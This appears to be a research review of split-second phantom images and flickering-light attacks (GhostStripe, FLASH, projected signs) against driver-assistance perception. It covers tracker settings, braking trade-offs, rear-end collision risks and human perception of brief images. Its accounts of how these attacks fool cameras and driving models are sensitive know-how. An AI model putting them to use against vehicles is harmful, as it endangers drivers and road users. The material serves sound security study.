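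They then inserted obstacles that did not exist. On the highway, the car made an emergency stop or braked hard in 41.8% of these runs. In 72.6% of those cases, the false obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. At ten scans a second, a common lidar rate, that is about three scans.

The second percentage is the share of short phantoms among those that made the car brake, not the chance that a short phantom makes it brake. If most of the inserted obstacles were short, most of the successful ones would be short too, even if longer ones worked better. The paper does not give the mix of durations, so that chance cannot be calculated. About 30% of the highway runs with a false obstacle (0.418 × 0.726) ended in hard braking for something that lasted under 0.3 seconds.

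The opposite error, in which the car ahead vanished from the simulated car's perception, did more damage. When the car ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared and began assessing the danger again, so it braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Jia and colleagues could interrupt a tracker for only 0.2 seconds, half the 0.4 seconds in the simulation.

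When the system detected an object in one frame but not the next, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs. A flickering image may be more likely to cause this than a single clean stop.

These results describe one simulated car, and the percentages can't be assumed to hold for cars on the road. Ganiuly and colleagues inserted the errors after the perception stage, as finished objects with plausible shapes, so the simulation doesn't measure how often an image on a screen would produce such an error. The controllers were deliberately simple, and the emergency brake had no persistence check until they added one as a safeguard. The work is a preprint that doesn't name the simulator. It also gives inconsistent figures for peak deceleration without errors, which never exceeded 6.0 m/s² in one passage but exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases in a later one.

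Production systems may respond in stages, which could reduce the effect. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) models an emergency brake that first warns the driver, then applies 90%, 95% and finally full braking as the time to collision falls below successive thresholds. A phantom that appears far ahead and vanishes quickly might trigger only the warning, but one that first appears close to the car could cross all the thresholds at once.

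### Why designers accept quick reactions

A higher hit count would remove many of these false alarms. Designers keep it low because failing to detect a pedestrian may kill someone, whereas braking needlessly usually just frightens people.

The trade-off can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a needless brake. If it does not, the expected cost is p times the cost of hitting someone. Braking is the better choice when

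p > cost of a needless brake ÷ (cost of a needless brake + cost of a missed pedestrian)

If hitting a pedestrian counts as 1,000 times worse than braking for nothing, the car should brake once the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds about 0.1%. The ratio is illustrative, and a manufacturer need not calculate it this way, but it shows why a cautious system may brake on evidence that a person would consider weak. The system can't brake for every weak detection, though, because drivers would turn off automatic braking if it activated eleven times an hour.

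Waiting to confirm a detection is also risky. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 17 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can decelerate at 6 m/s². If it brakes at once, it stops after 16.1 m. If it takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the pedestrian first, it travels 2.8 m in that time and hits her at about 17 km/h. Real brakes also need time to build up pressure, which makes both outcomes worse.

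The tracker is slower to drop an object than to accept one. With the values that Jia and colleagues quote, it accepts an object after a fifth of a second and takes two seconds to drop it. Ganiuly and colleagues add that emergency braking systems treat the decision to brake as irreversible once they have identified a hazard. Both choices protect a real pedestrian whom the detector briefly loses, but they also let the car keep reacting to a phantom after it has disappeared.

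#### When the radar finds nothing

It may seem that a second sensor should catch the error, but the Model X braked for the projected pedestrian despite its radar.

The absence of a radar echo doesn't prove the road is clear. A human body reflects radar poorly compared with a car, so the radar may miss a pedestrian the camera has detected. Radar software also commonly discounts echoes from stationary objects, because bridges, guardrails and manhole covers produce them all the time. If a car braked only when both sensors agreed, it would fail to brake for any pedestrian that either sensor missed. A designer who worries most about missed pedestrians will let the car brake on the camera's detection alone in at least some situations.

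A fake stop sign does not create a conflict between the camera and radar data. Radar measures distance and speed and cannot read a sign. A stop sign also normally stands beside the lane, so the radar should show an empty lane even when the sign is real.

Some designs brake only when radar and camera agree. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the radar first has to find an object between 3 and 25 m away. The software then examines only that part of the camera image. It brakes if that part passes an image test and the time to collision, minus a one-second safety margin, is below 2.5 seconds. A pedestrian projected onto flat asphalt would probably fail the first step, because nothing there would return an echo. A real pedestrian whom the radar missed would fail it too. The 25 m limit also restricts the design to fairly low speeds, because a car braking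 at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 64 m to stop.

### Models that drive directly from images

Ju and colleagues point to newer systems that may not have a separate tracker. A system without one has no hit count to raise or reserved age to shorten. The effect of a brief image then depends on how many earlier images the network receives and how it learned to weigh them. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown one of these models a false object for a fraction of a second and varied the duration. The available experiments vary other things, though some give hints.

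The simplest case is a network with no memory of earlier images. The small robot cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used one that turned each camera image directly into a steering target and sent a new command to the wheels every 50 milliseconds. This design doesn't filter out brief images, but the steering should return to normal soon after the image disappears because the network doesn't retain it. The experiment could not test this because its projection lasted eight seconds.

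Vision-language-action models, which produce driving decisions from images and text, can have a more unusual kind of memory, a written record of recent events. The model in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) receives one front-camera image and a written record of the car's state and of the last six time steps, which cover three seconds. If a car used one image every half second, a 0.4-second phantom would appear in at most one image. The model would no longer have that image when it made its next decision, but if the car had braked, the written record could include the braking. The experimenters altered each step's image independently and deliberately excluded effects that build up over time, so they did not test this.

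Other tests resemble the McDonald's advertisement but leave the image in place. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of test scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, includes pictures of a walking child or a red light printed on an advertisement or a bus stop. The car should drive on. A model that brakes for the printed child has the same weakness as the Tesla, but the scenario cannot be used to measure how long the child would have to be visible to trigger braking.

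A driving agent that ignores a half-second phantom stop sign may also ignore real ones. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which tested a false stop sign on a driving agent, found only one agent in its collection that reliably stopped for real signs. That agent, SimLingo, uses a language model to interpret the camera image. The paper suggests that the others may have learned to treat stop signs as unimportant because the competition they were built for penalises running one only lightly.

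*AD²* (2026), which presents one of these attacks, notes that very few studies have attacked a complete driving model in a closed loop, where each decision changes the next image. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) claims to be the first work to address the time dimension of attacks on video-language models for driving. That claim, made in a preprint, is weak evidence that nobody else has tried, but it is consistent with the lack of published results.

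A momentary error can interrupt a journey much more easily than it can redirect one, and this seems likely to hold for these models as well. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which concerns diverting a vehicle to another destination, argues that the attacker must consistently influence many decisions, because the car may otherwise return to its route. Braking is especially vulnerable to brief errors because slowing for half a second shortens the gap to the vehicle behind, and the gap does not reopen when the error ends.

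### The danger to the car behind

Suppose two cars are travelling on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 36 m apart. This 1.2-second gap is short but common in traffic. The first car brakes at 6 m/s² for a phantom. The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard.

Suppose first that the braking lasts one second. The first car slows to 24 m/s and holds that speed. By the time the second driver reacts, the first car has travelled 39 m and the second 45 m, so 30 m of the gap remains. The gap shrinks by another 3 m while the second car slows to the same speed, which leaves the cars 27 m apart.

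If the first car brakes to a standstill, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 m. The second car travels 45 m before its driver reacts and then needs the same 75 m, for a total of 120 m. Only 111 m are available, which is the 36 m gap plus the 75 m that the first car covered. The second car hits the first after 4.75 seconds, when it is travelling 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster.

Between these two cases, the arithmetic is simple. If both cars brake equally hard, then

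gap lost = speed lost by the first car × reaction time of the second driver

If a car brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by 9 m for each second of braking. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches* assumes that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. With that reaction time, the gap shrinks by 15 m for each second of braking. The table shows the smallest remaining gap.

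| The first car brakes for | Reaction after 1.5 s | Reaction after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 32 m | 30 m |
| 1 s | 27 m | 21 m |
| 2.2 s | 16 m | 3 m |
| 4 s | 0 m | Collision |
| 5 s (full stop) | Collision | Collision |

The 0.4 and 2.2 seconds are the display time and track lifetime from the earlier example. If the car brakes only while the image is visible, the follower barely notices. If it brakes for as long as the track exists, an inattentive follower comes within a car's length of it. If the phantom makes the car stop completely, even the quicker driver hits it.

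Simulations give limited support to the same conclusion. In the experiments of Ganiuly and colleagues, the headway fell below 1.2 seconds, the starting gap in the motorway example, after 38.7% of the false brakings. *MirrorGuard* (2026) simulates Autoware with a following car and a mirror that produces a false obstacle in the lidar data. The first car stopped in every run with the mirror, and the follower, which reacted after 1.75 seconds, hit it every time. The false obstacle stayed in place as the car approached, so the experiment corresponds to the last row of the table, not to a split-second display.

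The false obstacle in *MirrorGuard* also shows how a track can end early, though the planner still stopped the car. As the car approached, the visible part of the phantom shrank and the detector's confidence that the phantom was a car fell. The tracker then deleted the track, even though the lidar was still receiving more than a hundred false returns per scan.

The example leaves out whether the second driver is looking at the brake lights, whether the second car has its own emergency braking, and whether its tyres are as good, all of which matter on a real road. A car can also pass a brief image before it has slowed much. *PHANTOM* warns of rear-end collisions when a simulated car has only 0.18 seconds to react at 50 mph, but the car covers 4 m in that time and is past the image almost as soon as its brakes begin to work. It becomes a serious danger to others if it keeps braking after that.

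In one Tesla test, the Model X slowed by 4 mph (1.8 m/s) for the projected pedestrian, so a following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would lose less than 3 m of the gap before reacting. In the other, the car stopped for the stop sign in the advertisement.

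## Light that changes faster than the eye can follow

A stop sign shown for half a second is visible to anyone looking at the screen at that moment. Other attacks use a lamp that may stay on for minutes but flickers so fast that people see a steady light. A camera collects light in short, separate exposures, so its image can show stripes, glare or dark areas that nobody at the scene saw.

A single pulse of fast-flickering light begins and ends within one camera frame and alters only part of it, whereas the half-second sign looks the same in many consecutive frames. The attacks in this group change how real signs and obstacles look to the camera, rather than adding a picture of an object to the scene as a projector does.

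### When flicker becomes invisible

A lamp that flickers fast enough looks steady, with a brightness close to its average over time. Vision scientists call this flicker fusion. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (Davis, Hsieh and Lee, 2015) gives the rate at which this usually happens as 50 to 90 hertz (cycles a second). A 2022 review, *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing*, lists the factors that affect this rate as the depth of the flicker, the lamp's brightness, colour, size and distance, the ambient light, and the part of the viewer's retina that receives the image.

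People can also notice much faster flicker indirectly. Davis and colleagues found that viewers saw flicker artefacts at over 500 hertz when a display contained sharp edges. *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* (2026) found that small solid squares looked steady at just under 50 hertz, but viewers still reported flicker in outlined letters at up to 250 hertz.

One reason is that the eyes move. During a quick glance, successive flashes land on different parts of the retina and can leave a row of separate images, called a phantom array (unrelated to phantom attacks). According to *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, a 2026 review, the array is particularly visible at night, when it stands out against a dark scene. A rate above 90 hertz is therefore not enough to show that an attack is invisible. Showing that would require a test with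 observers who move their eyes as drivers do.

Fast flicker is also common on ordinary roads. Some street lamps flicker at 100 hertz because of the alternating mains supply, and some LEDs dim by switching rapidly on and off, as *A flashing light may not be that flashy* explains. A camera can pick up this flicker even when nobody has tampered with the lamp.

### How flicker turns into stripes

Many vehicle cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image sensor row by row, usually from top to bottom. Each row starts its exposure slightly later than the one above. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, used a camera with 1,088 rows and a delay of 30 microseconds from each row to the next. The delay between the first row and the last is

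1,087 × 0.03 ms = 32.6 ms

which is almost the whole interval between frames at 30 frames a second. The top and bottom of one picture therefore show the scene at different times.

Suppose this camera exposes each row very briefly and films a wall lit only by an ordinary 100-hertz lamp, which goes from bright to dim and back every 10 milliseconds.

| Row | Exposure starts at | Lamp | Row in the image |
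|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | Bright | Light |
| 167 | 5 ms | Dim | Dark |
| 334 | 10 ms | Bright | Light |
| 501 | 15 ms | Dim | Dark |
| 667 | 20 ms | Bright | Light |
| 834 | 25 ms | Dim | Dark |
| 1,001 | 30 ms | Bright | Light |

The wall is evenly lit at every instant, but the picture has horizontal bands. If the lamp changed colour instead of brightness, the bands would be coloured.

The bands depend on a short exposure. If each row collected light for 10 milliseconds, it would receive one full cycle of the lamp, and every row would be equally bright. The next frame starts 33.3 milliseconds after the first, when the lamp is a third of the way through a cycle, so the bands appear in different rows and seem to roll up or down the wall in a video.

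Because of this movement, a detector or sign reader may make a different error in each frame, so ordinary flicker is a poor way to fool a car's vision system.

### Stripes on a traffic sign

The first rolling-shutter attacks on image recognition worked on single frames. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles and colleagues used flickering room light to make software misidentify objects. In *They See Me Rollin'*, from the same year, Köhler and colleagues shone a laser into a camera's lens. Guo and colleagues report that this method hid up to 75% of objects from a detector and delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists in a driving simulator. In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan and colleagues used a laser stripe to interfere with the recognition of traffic-light colours.

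Guo and colleagues' GhostStripe system lights the traffic sign, not the car's camera. A lamp near the sign changes colour too fast for people to follow, and the camera records coloured stripes across the sign. The system tracks the approaching car and adjusts the light to keep the stripes in roughly the same place on the sign from frame to frame. The first of its two versions needs no contact with the car, but it doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong sign the software will report. The second does, but someone must first attach a sensor to the wiring of the car's camera.

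The researchers tested GhostStripe on a real road in daytime, under partly cloudy skies. They mounted a camera behind a car's windscreen, using one from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving system, and drove towards a stop sign, mostly at about 10 km/h. They built their own recognition software from a standard detector and a sign classifier, and it read the signs without error when the attack was off.

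The published figure of "up to 94%" comes from the best run of the first version, in which the software gave the same wrong reading in over 94% of frames. On average, the software misread the sign in 73% to 82% of frames, depending on how much the researchers knew about the classifier, but the most common wrong reading appeared in only about half of them. For the second version, the wrong reading the researchers had chosen appeared in about 83% of frames on average and 97% in the best run. When the researchers played the light pattern without matching it to the camera and the car, the software misread 54.5% of frames, and the most common error appeared in 22.4%.

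Runs at about 20 and 30 km/h gave similar results. Bright ambient light weakened the attack by washing out the stripes, especially on a reflective sign at a distance. Longer exposures also weakened it by blurring the stripes, and in the laboratory the second version failed at every distance when the exposure was 4 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues argue that vehicle cameras usually need exposures under 2 milliseconds to avoid motion blur, so longer exposures may not protect a car in daylight.

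A distant sign covers fewer rows of the image, and the camera exposes those rows at nearly the same moment, so the stripes are less distinct. The second version produced the intended reading in 46.7% of frames when the sign first came into view, compared with more than 80% once the car was within 25 m. A car that stores sign readings might therefore save the correct one before the stripes become effective.

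Most of the dangerous misreadings would make a car fail to stop, such as misreading a stop sign as a priority-road sign, but the opposite error is also possible. With the camera stationary, the second version made the classifier read an 80 km/h speed-limit sign as a stop sign in 99.6% of frames when the researchers had full knowledge of the classifier, but in 10.9% when they could only query it. A car that acted on this reading might brake for no visible reason.

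No car in these experiments acted on a misread sign. Guo and colleagues did not test a complete driving system because they knew of no public one that responded to traffic signs as it drove. A simulated test now seems feasible with SimLingo, the agent in *Dynamic Deception* that stops for real signs. Guo and colleagues infer from the 50-to-90-hertz limit that the flicker is invisible, but they did not test this with observers. People would still see the lamp, and the sign would look brighter.

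### Merging exposures taken at different moments

A single exposure often can't capture both a dark road and the headlights on it. Many cameras therefore use temporal HDR (high dynamic range), which takes several exposures of different lengths one after another and merges them into one image. Shorter exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and longer ones in shadows. This works only if the lighting stays much the same from the first exposure to the last.

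In *Lights, Camera, Attack* (September 2026), Domeke, Kühr and colleagues used pulsed light to break this condition. Their method, FLASH, shines a rapidly pulsing lamp at the camera, so some exposures receive more of the added light than others. The long exposure is usually the most likely to catch a pulse.

It may seem odd that extra light can darken a picture. The camera estimates the brightness of each point by dividing the light in each exposure by its duration, then takes a weighted average:

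estimated brightness = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Here b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the brightness estimates from the three exposures, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. Suppose a point has a true brightness of 10, and pulses raise the estimate from the long exposure to 40. With equal weights, the result is (10 + 10 + 40) ÷ 3 = 20, twice the true value. If this happens over much of the image, the software that adapts the merged image to a normal screen may treat the whole scene as brighter than it is and darken it too much. The camera may instead discard the long exposure because it is overexposed, and the short exposures may capture too little light to show dark objects. Domeke and colleagues offer both explanations, but they could not look inside the commercial cameras to confirm either.

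Tests on eight camera platforms, seven of them indoors, gave widely varying results. Compared with steady light of the same measured strength, pulsed light reduced brightness by at least 80% in half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and in 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the twenty control trials. Several other cameras produced brighter images instead.

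A Raspberry Pi camera running without HDR lost at least half the image brightness in 27% of frames. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera that doesn't merge exposures, although such extreme darkening was much rarer on this camera than on the iPhone or the Wyze.

#### The parked car

The eighth platform was a comma 3X, a device with a windscreen camera that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The researchers fitted it in a parked car and placed the lamp a short distance in front. They compared images taken with the lamp pulsing and with it off.

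| Area of the image | Median change in brightness | Change in the darkest frame | Frames that lost half their brightness or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | +234% | −62% | 23.0% |
| Speed-limit sign | +102% | +21% | 0% |
| Pedestrian | +305% | +204% | 0% |

The 23.0% is 23 frames out of 100, which is a few seconds of video. In the typical frame, the cone area became brighter. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. The areas around the sign and the pedestrian never darkened, though glare from the lamp obscured parts of the scene.

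The cone darkened intermittently, and the effect on a car would depend on how long each dark spell lasted. A tracker that keeps lost objects for 60 frames would still have the cone in memory after 23 dark frames in a row, while one that keeps them for five could lose it much sooner.

OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under the pulses it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal state and say they did not establish a failure of detection, planning or vehicle control. So the missing path doesn't show whether the software decided to brake or drive on.

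The car test also had no steady-light control, unlike the indoor tests. Any bright lamp can cause glare and make a camera reduce its exposure, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pulsing. Some of the images contained a dark horizontal band, which a rolling shutter can also produce under flickering light, so the HDR merging may be only part of the explanation.

The effect was much stronger in the dark and at short range. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell by nearly four fifths when the distance quadrupled, and by about nine tenths when the researchers raised the ambient light from zero to 27 lux, roughly the level under good street lighting. In simulated daylight, the brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest range. In the simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, so a car at 50 km/h might spend only 0.7 seconds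 within the most effective range, but nobody has tested this. A camera that rejected inconsistent exposures before merging them could also reduce the effect.

### Emergency lights without an attacker

Even lights that flash slowly enough for everyone to see can disturb detection. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied emergency-vehicle lights because of 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The team included Ben Nassi and Yisroel Mirsky, who also worked on the phantom experiments.

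Researchers mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars, filmed them with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran the videos through four widely used detectors. In the Tesla footage, the detectors recognised the car with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 0.4 when the lights were on. In one pair of frames, it was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

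The cause appears to be lens flare, which is light scattered inside the lens. It changes the car's colours and tones in the image, and the detector's confidence rises and falls in time with the flashes. The size of the effect depended on the lights. With one set, a detector still found the car with at least 0.9 confidence in 90% of frames, while with another set a fifth of its confidence scores were below 0.4.

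The researchers added three trackers to one of the detectors, and none made up for its missed detections. This is expected of trackers that output only active tracks, but more surprising for ByteTrack, which also uses low-confidence detections. However, the test used only one video.

The problem occurred mainly in the dark. In a separate series filmed with a phone, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. A score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so a detector can still report a car when its confidence is unstable.

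Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector or the unpublished crash data, and they caution that their results may not explain the 16 crashes, in which driver distraction was already known to be a major cause. NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover adversarial changes to the environment, but this does not address the problem of ordinary emergency lights, which can occur without an attacker.

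### What people would notice, and whether a car braked

GhostStripe is probably the hardest of these to notice because its lamp looks like ordinary sign lighting, although its colours could separate into a phantom array when a driver glances past it at night. A FLASH lamp is easier to notice, even if its pulses blend together, because a bright light aimed at a windscreen camera also shines towards the driver. It works best in darkness, when glare is most obvious. Emergency lights are designed to be noticed.

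| Work | What a person would probably see | State of the car | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostStripe | A sign lit by a steady lamp | Moving, with the researchers' own camera and software | Not tested |
| FLASH | A bright lamp in front of the car | Parked | Not tested |
| PaniCar | Flashing emergency lights | Recorded video only | Not tested |

None of these experiments made a moving commercial car brake. They mostly point to a danger other than phantom braking, because a car that misses a stop sign, a cone or a parked police car is more likely to brake too late or not at all. The main exception is the speed-limit sign that the classifier labelled as a stop sign, but the camera was stationary in that test.

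## Why people do not notice or do not understand what they saw

The Ben-Gurion phantoms changed slowly enough for people to see, unlike a lamp that flickers too fast to notice. A person looking straight at the screen would see both the 125-millisecond sign that fooled the Mobileye device and the 500-millisecond one that stopped the Model X. If drivers miss these images, it is mostly because of where they are looking, what they are paying attention to and what appears next.

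Yisroel Mirsky made a stronger claim when the billboard results came out. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* (2020) quotes him as saying that the driver "won't even notice at all" and that people won't understand why the car reacted. The second part of this claim could be true even if the first is false.

### Four steps from the eye to an explanation

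To explain why the car braked, a witness has to get through four steps. Light from the image must reach the eye, the witness must consciously see the image, remember it for long enough to report it, and connect it with what the car did. A failure at any step leaves the braking unexplained. The chance of getting through all four is

P(explains) = P(reaches the eye) × P(sees, if it reached the eye) × P(remembers, if seen) × P(connects, if remembered)

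If each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time, only 24% of witnesses would reach the right explanation (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The 70% is illustrative, but it shows how an image can be quite visible and still leave most witnesses puzzled.

The first step seldom fails completely for someone facing the billboard. People blink about 15 times a minute, for roughly 0.2 seconds each time, so a 125-millisecond image shown at a random moment has about a 2% chance of falling entirely within a blink. A 500-millisecond image lasts too long for a blink to hide it completely. Drivers are more likely to miss an image entirely because they are looking at a phone or over a shoulder.

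### How briefly people can see a picture

Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, tested how briefly a picture can be shown and still be understood. RSVP, or rapid serial visual presentation, shows pictures one after another in the same place with no gap. The 32 volunteers watched sequences of six colour photographs, each shown for 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds. Half of them read a short description, such as "traffic jam" or "bear catching fish", just before the sequence, and the other half read it just afterwards. They then answered whether a matching picture had appeared. The volunteers had not seen any of the photographs before, and the target was never first or last, so other pictures always came before and after it.

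Viewers correctly reported the target in 69% to 75% of the trials that contained one, depending on its place in the sequence. In a second experiment with 12 pictures and new volunteers, the range was 54% to 76%. These hit rates are averages over the four durations, not the rates for 13 milliseconds alone, and they include some lucky guesses, since a person can say yes without having seen the target.

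Potter and colleagues therefore used d′ (d-prime), a measure that separates the ability to detect something from a tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(rate of correct yes answers) − z(rate of false yes answers)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the viewer is guessing. The average d′ at 13 milliseconds can be calculated from the published test statistics, because each t value is the average d′ divided by its standard error. The last column gives the accuracy an unbiased viewer with that d′ would have if half the sequences contained the target.

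| Pictures in the sequence | Description given | d′ at 13 ms | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Before | 0.72 | 64% |
| 6 | After | 1.10 | 71% |
| 12 | Before | 0.50 | 60% |
| 12 | After | 0.44 | 59% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people took in some information from a picture shown for 13 milliseconds, though not reliably. They did so even when they learned what to look for only after the picture had gone.

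#### The dispute over masking

A mask is an image that interferes with the processing of another image shown just before or after it. The photographs in the sequences were meant to mask each other, but many had large plain areas, such as sky, which interfere very little. Parts of a target could have lingered in the viewer's visual system after the next photograph replaced it, so the brain may have had more than 13 milliseconds to process them.

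Later experiments kept the design but surrounded the target with dense patterns of coloured lines. Viewers did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds but still recognised pictures at 53 milliseconds. A follow-up with finer time steps put the limit at about 35 milliseconds.

Much of the argument is about whether the brain can recognise a scene in a single forward pass or needs signals sent back from higher to lower visual areas. Potter and colleagues favoured the single pass. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, a study of brain activity, challenges this view because early visual areas became active again late in the process. The answer matters little for a roadside phantom, because even the stricter limit of 35 to 53 milliseconds is less than half of the 125 milliseconds that worked on the Mobileye device and about a tenth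 of the 500 used on the Tesla.

However, the laboratory viewers had an easier task than a driver does. They sat 50 cm from a screen, looked directly at a picture about 10 degrees wide, and had nothing else to do. If the stop sign in the McDonald's advertisement was 15 cm wide, it would have appeared about half a degree wide from 15 m away. The experiments show that people can see images this brief, but not that a driver would notice a small sign beside the road.

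### Where the driver is looking

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. They move their eyes three or four times a second, so each fixation, the pause between movements, lasts roughly 250 to 330 milliseconds. A 125-millisecond image can appear and disappear while the driver is looking at the car ahead. A 500-millisecond image lasts longer than a typical fixation, so the driver has at least one chance to look at it.

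An image that appears suddenly can attract the eyes, but an eye movement usually takes about 200 milliseconds to begin. By then a 125-millisecond sign has disappeared, and the driver sees only the ordinary advertisement. A 500-millisecond sign would stay visible for almost 300 milliseconds more, ample time to recognise it. People may therefore notice the longer display much more often, although both count as split-second attacks.

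Drivers may not be looking at the billboard when the image appears. In *Driver Visual Behavior in the Presence of Commercial Electronic Variable Message Signs*, Perez and colleagues (2012) tracked drivers' eyes on real roads in two American cities for the Federal Highway Administration. The drivers spent between 73% and 85% of their time looking at the road ahead. Their fixations on digital billboards averaged 379 milliseconds, compared with 335 on conventional ones, and the longest on a digital billboard lasted 1.3 seconds.

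Consider a driver who looks at a billboard once, for 0.38 seconds, during a ten-second approach. If a phantom appears at a random moment in that time, the chance that the look overlaps with it is roughly

(duration of the phantom + duration of the look) ÷ duration of the approach

This gives 9% for a 500-millisecond image and 5% for a 125-millisecond one. Five separate looks would raise the figures to at most 44% and 25%. The calculation treats the driver's looks as unrelated to what is on the screen, which is doubtful. In *A field study on the effects of digital billboards on glance behavior during highway driving* (2016), Belyusar and colleagues recorded 123 drivers and found more and longer glances towards digital billboards, especially when the advertisement changed. A phantom also changes what is on the screen, so it might attract looks that the calculation leaves out.

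People can get some information from a brief image far from where they are looking. In *Detection of animals in natural images using far peripheral vision*, Thorpe and colleagues (2001) flashed photographs at different angles from the centre of gaze. Even at about 70 degrees, close to the edge of the visual field, people could tell whether a picture contained an animal in about 60% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. But those photographs were large and stood alone. Objects in side vision become hard to identify when others are close to them, an effect called crowding. A common rule of thumb is that other objects interfere if they are within half the object's distance from the centre of gaze. For a sign 10 degrees from where the driver is looking, anything within about 5 degrees of the sign could interfere, which would include everything on an ordinary billboard seen from a distance.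 So the driver might notice a flicker of red without recognising a stop sign.

#### Drivers who let the car steer

Split-second phantoms matter most when the car can act by itself, and drivers of such cars look at the road less. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions on which Tesla owners took back control from Autopilot on the highway. Before taking over, the drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did afterward, and they didn't compensate with longer looks ahead.

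The study did not examine looks at billboards separately, so it's hard to tell what its findings mean for them. A driver who watches the centre screen or a phone will miss a billboard, but one who has handed over the steering and looks around at the scenery may be more likely to see it than someone driving by hand.

### What follows the image

The visual system keeps processing a picture for a while after it disappears into a blank screen, but another picture shown in its place can interrupt that processing. This is called backward masking. *Visual word recognition* describes an experiment in which people saw two words at once for 17 milliseconds, and patterns then appeared in their place. When the patterns came quickly, people could recognise only one of the words. When the patterns came 400 milliseconds later, people categorised the words by meaning almost perfectly if they had to attend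 to only one, and about 95% correctly if they had to attend to both. The words were visible for equally long in both cases, so the longer delay before the mask made the difference. *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation* cites an earlier estimate that leaving a picture unmasked is worth about 100 milliseconds of extra viewing.

On a billboard, the advertisement continues after the phantom sign disappears, and whatever replaces the sign acts as a mask. In the repeat of Potter and colleagues' experiment, lines interfered most with pictures shown for 13 or 27 milliseconds, but photographs interfered more with those shown for 53 or 80. A moving advertisement may therefore be a fairly good mask for images that people have had time to see. But when a sign is shown for 500 milliseconds, masking probably does little to stop someone who is looking at it from recognising it.

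Remembering a picture takes more time than recognizing it. Broers, Potter and Nieuwenstein (2018), in *Enhanced recognition of memorable pictures in ultra-fast RSVP*, cite earlier findings that people need on average about 500 milliseconds of undisturbed processing to keep a picture in longer-term memory. A picture shown for about 100 milliseconds and followed by a 400-millisecond blank is remembered almost as well as one visible for the full 500 milliseconds. When pictures were shown in rapid sequence, later recognition rose from near chance at 100 milliseconds per picture to over 90% at one second per picture.

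By this measure, a stop sign shown for 500 milliseconds is visible for just about long enough, if the driver looks at it from the start. A driver who notices it halfway through has 250 milliseconds before the advertisement returns. With a 125-millisecond sign, a driver has a quarter of the time needed, and could recognise the sign but be unable to report it a minute later. The comparison is rough, because each new picture in the laboratory replaced the whole of the previous one, whereas only a corner of the billboard may change.

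Some pictures are also easier to remember than others. Broers and colleagues tested 32 people with photographs that earlier viewers had found memorable or forgettable, shown in sequences of six. People did better on the memorable ones at every duration from 13 to 360 milliseconds. The gap in d′ grew from about 0.4 at 13 milliseconds to about 1.3 at 80, and people did not improve on the forgettable pictures until these were shown for longer than about 120 milliseconds. The experiment did not test road signs specifically. A stop sign's strong colour and familiar shape should make it quick to recognise, but drivers see so many stop signs that one more may not stand out in memory.

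### Looking without seeing

People can look directly at an object and fail to notice it because their attention is on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. A woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds, ten times as long as the stop sign was shown to the Tesla. Of the 192 viewers, 46% did not notice the woman or the gorilla.

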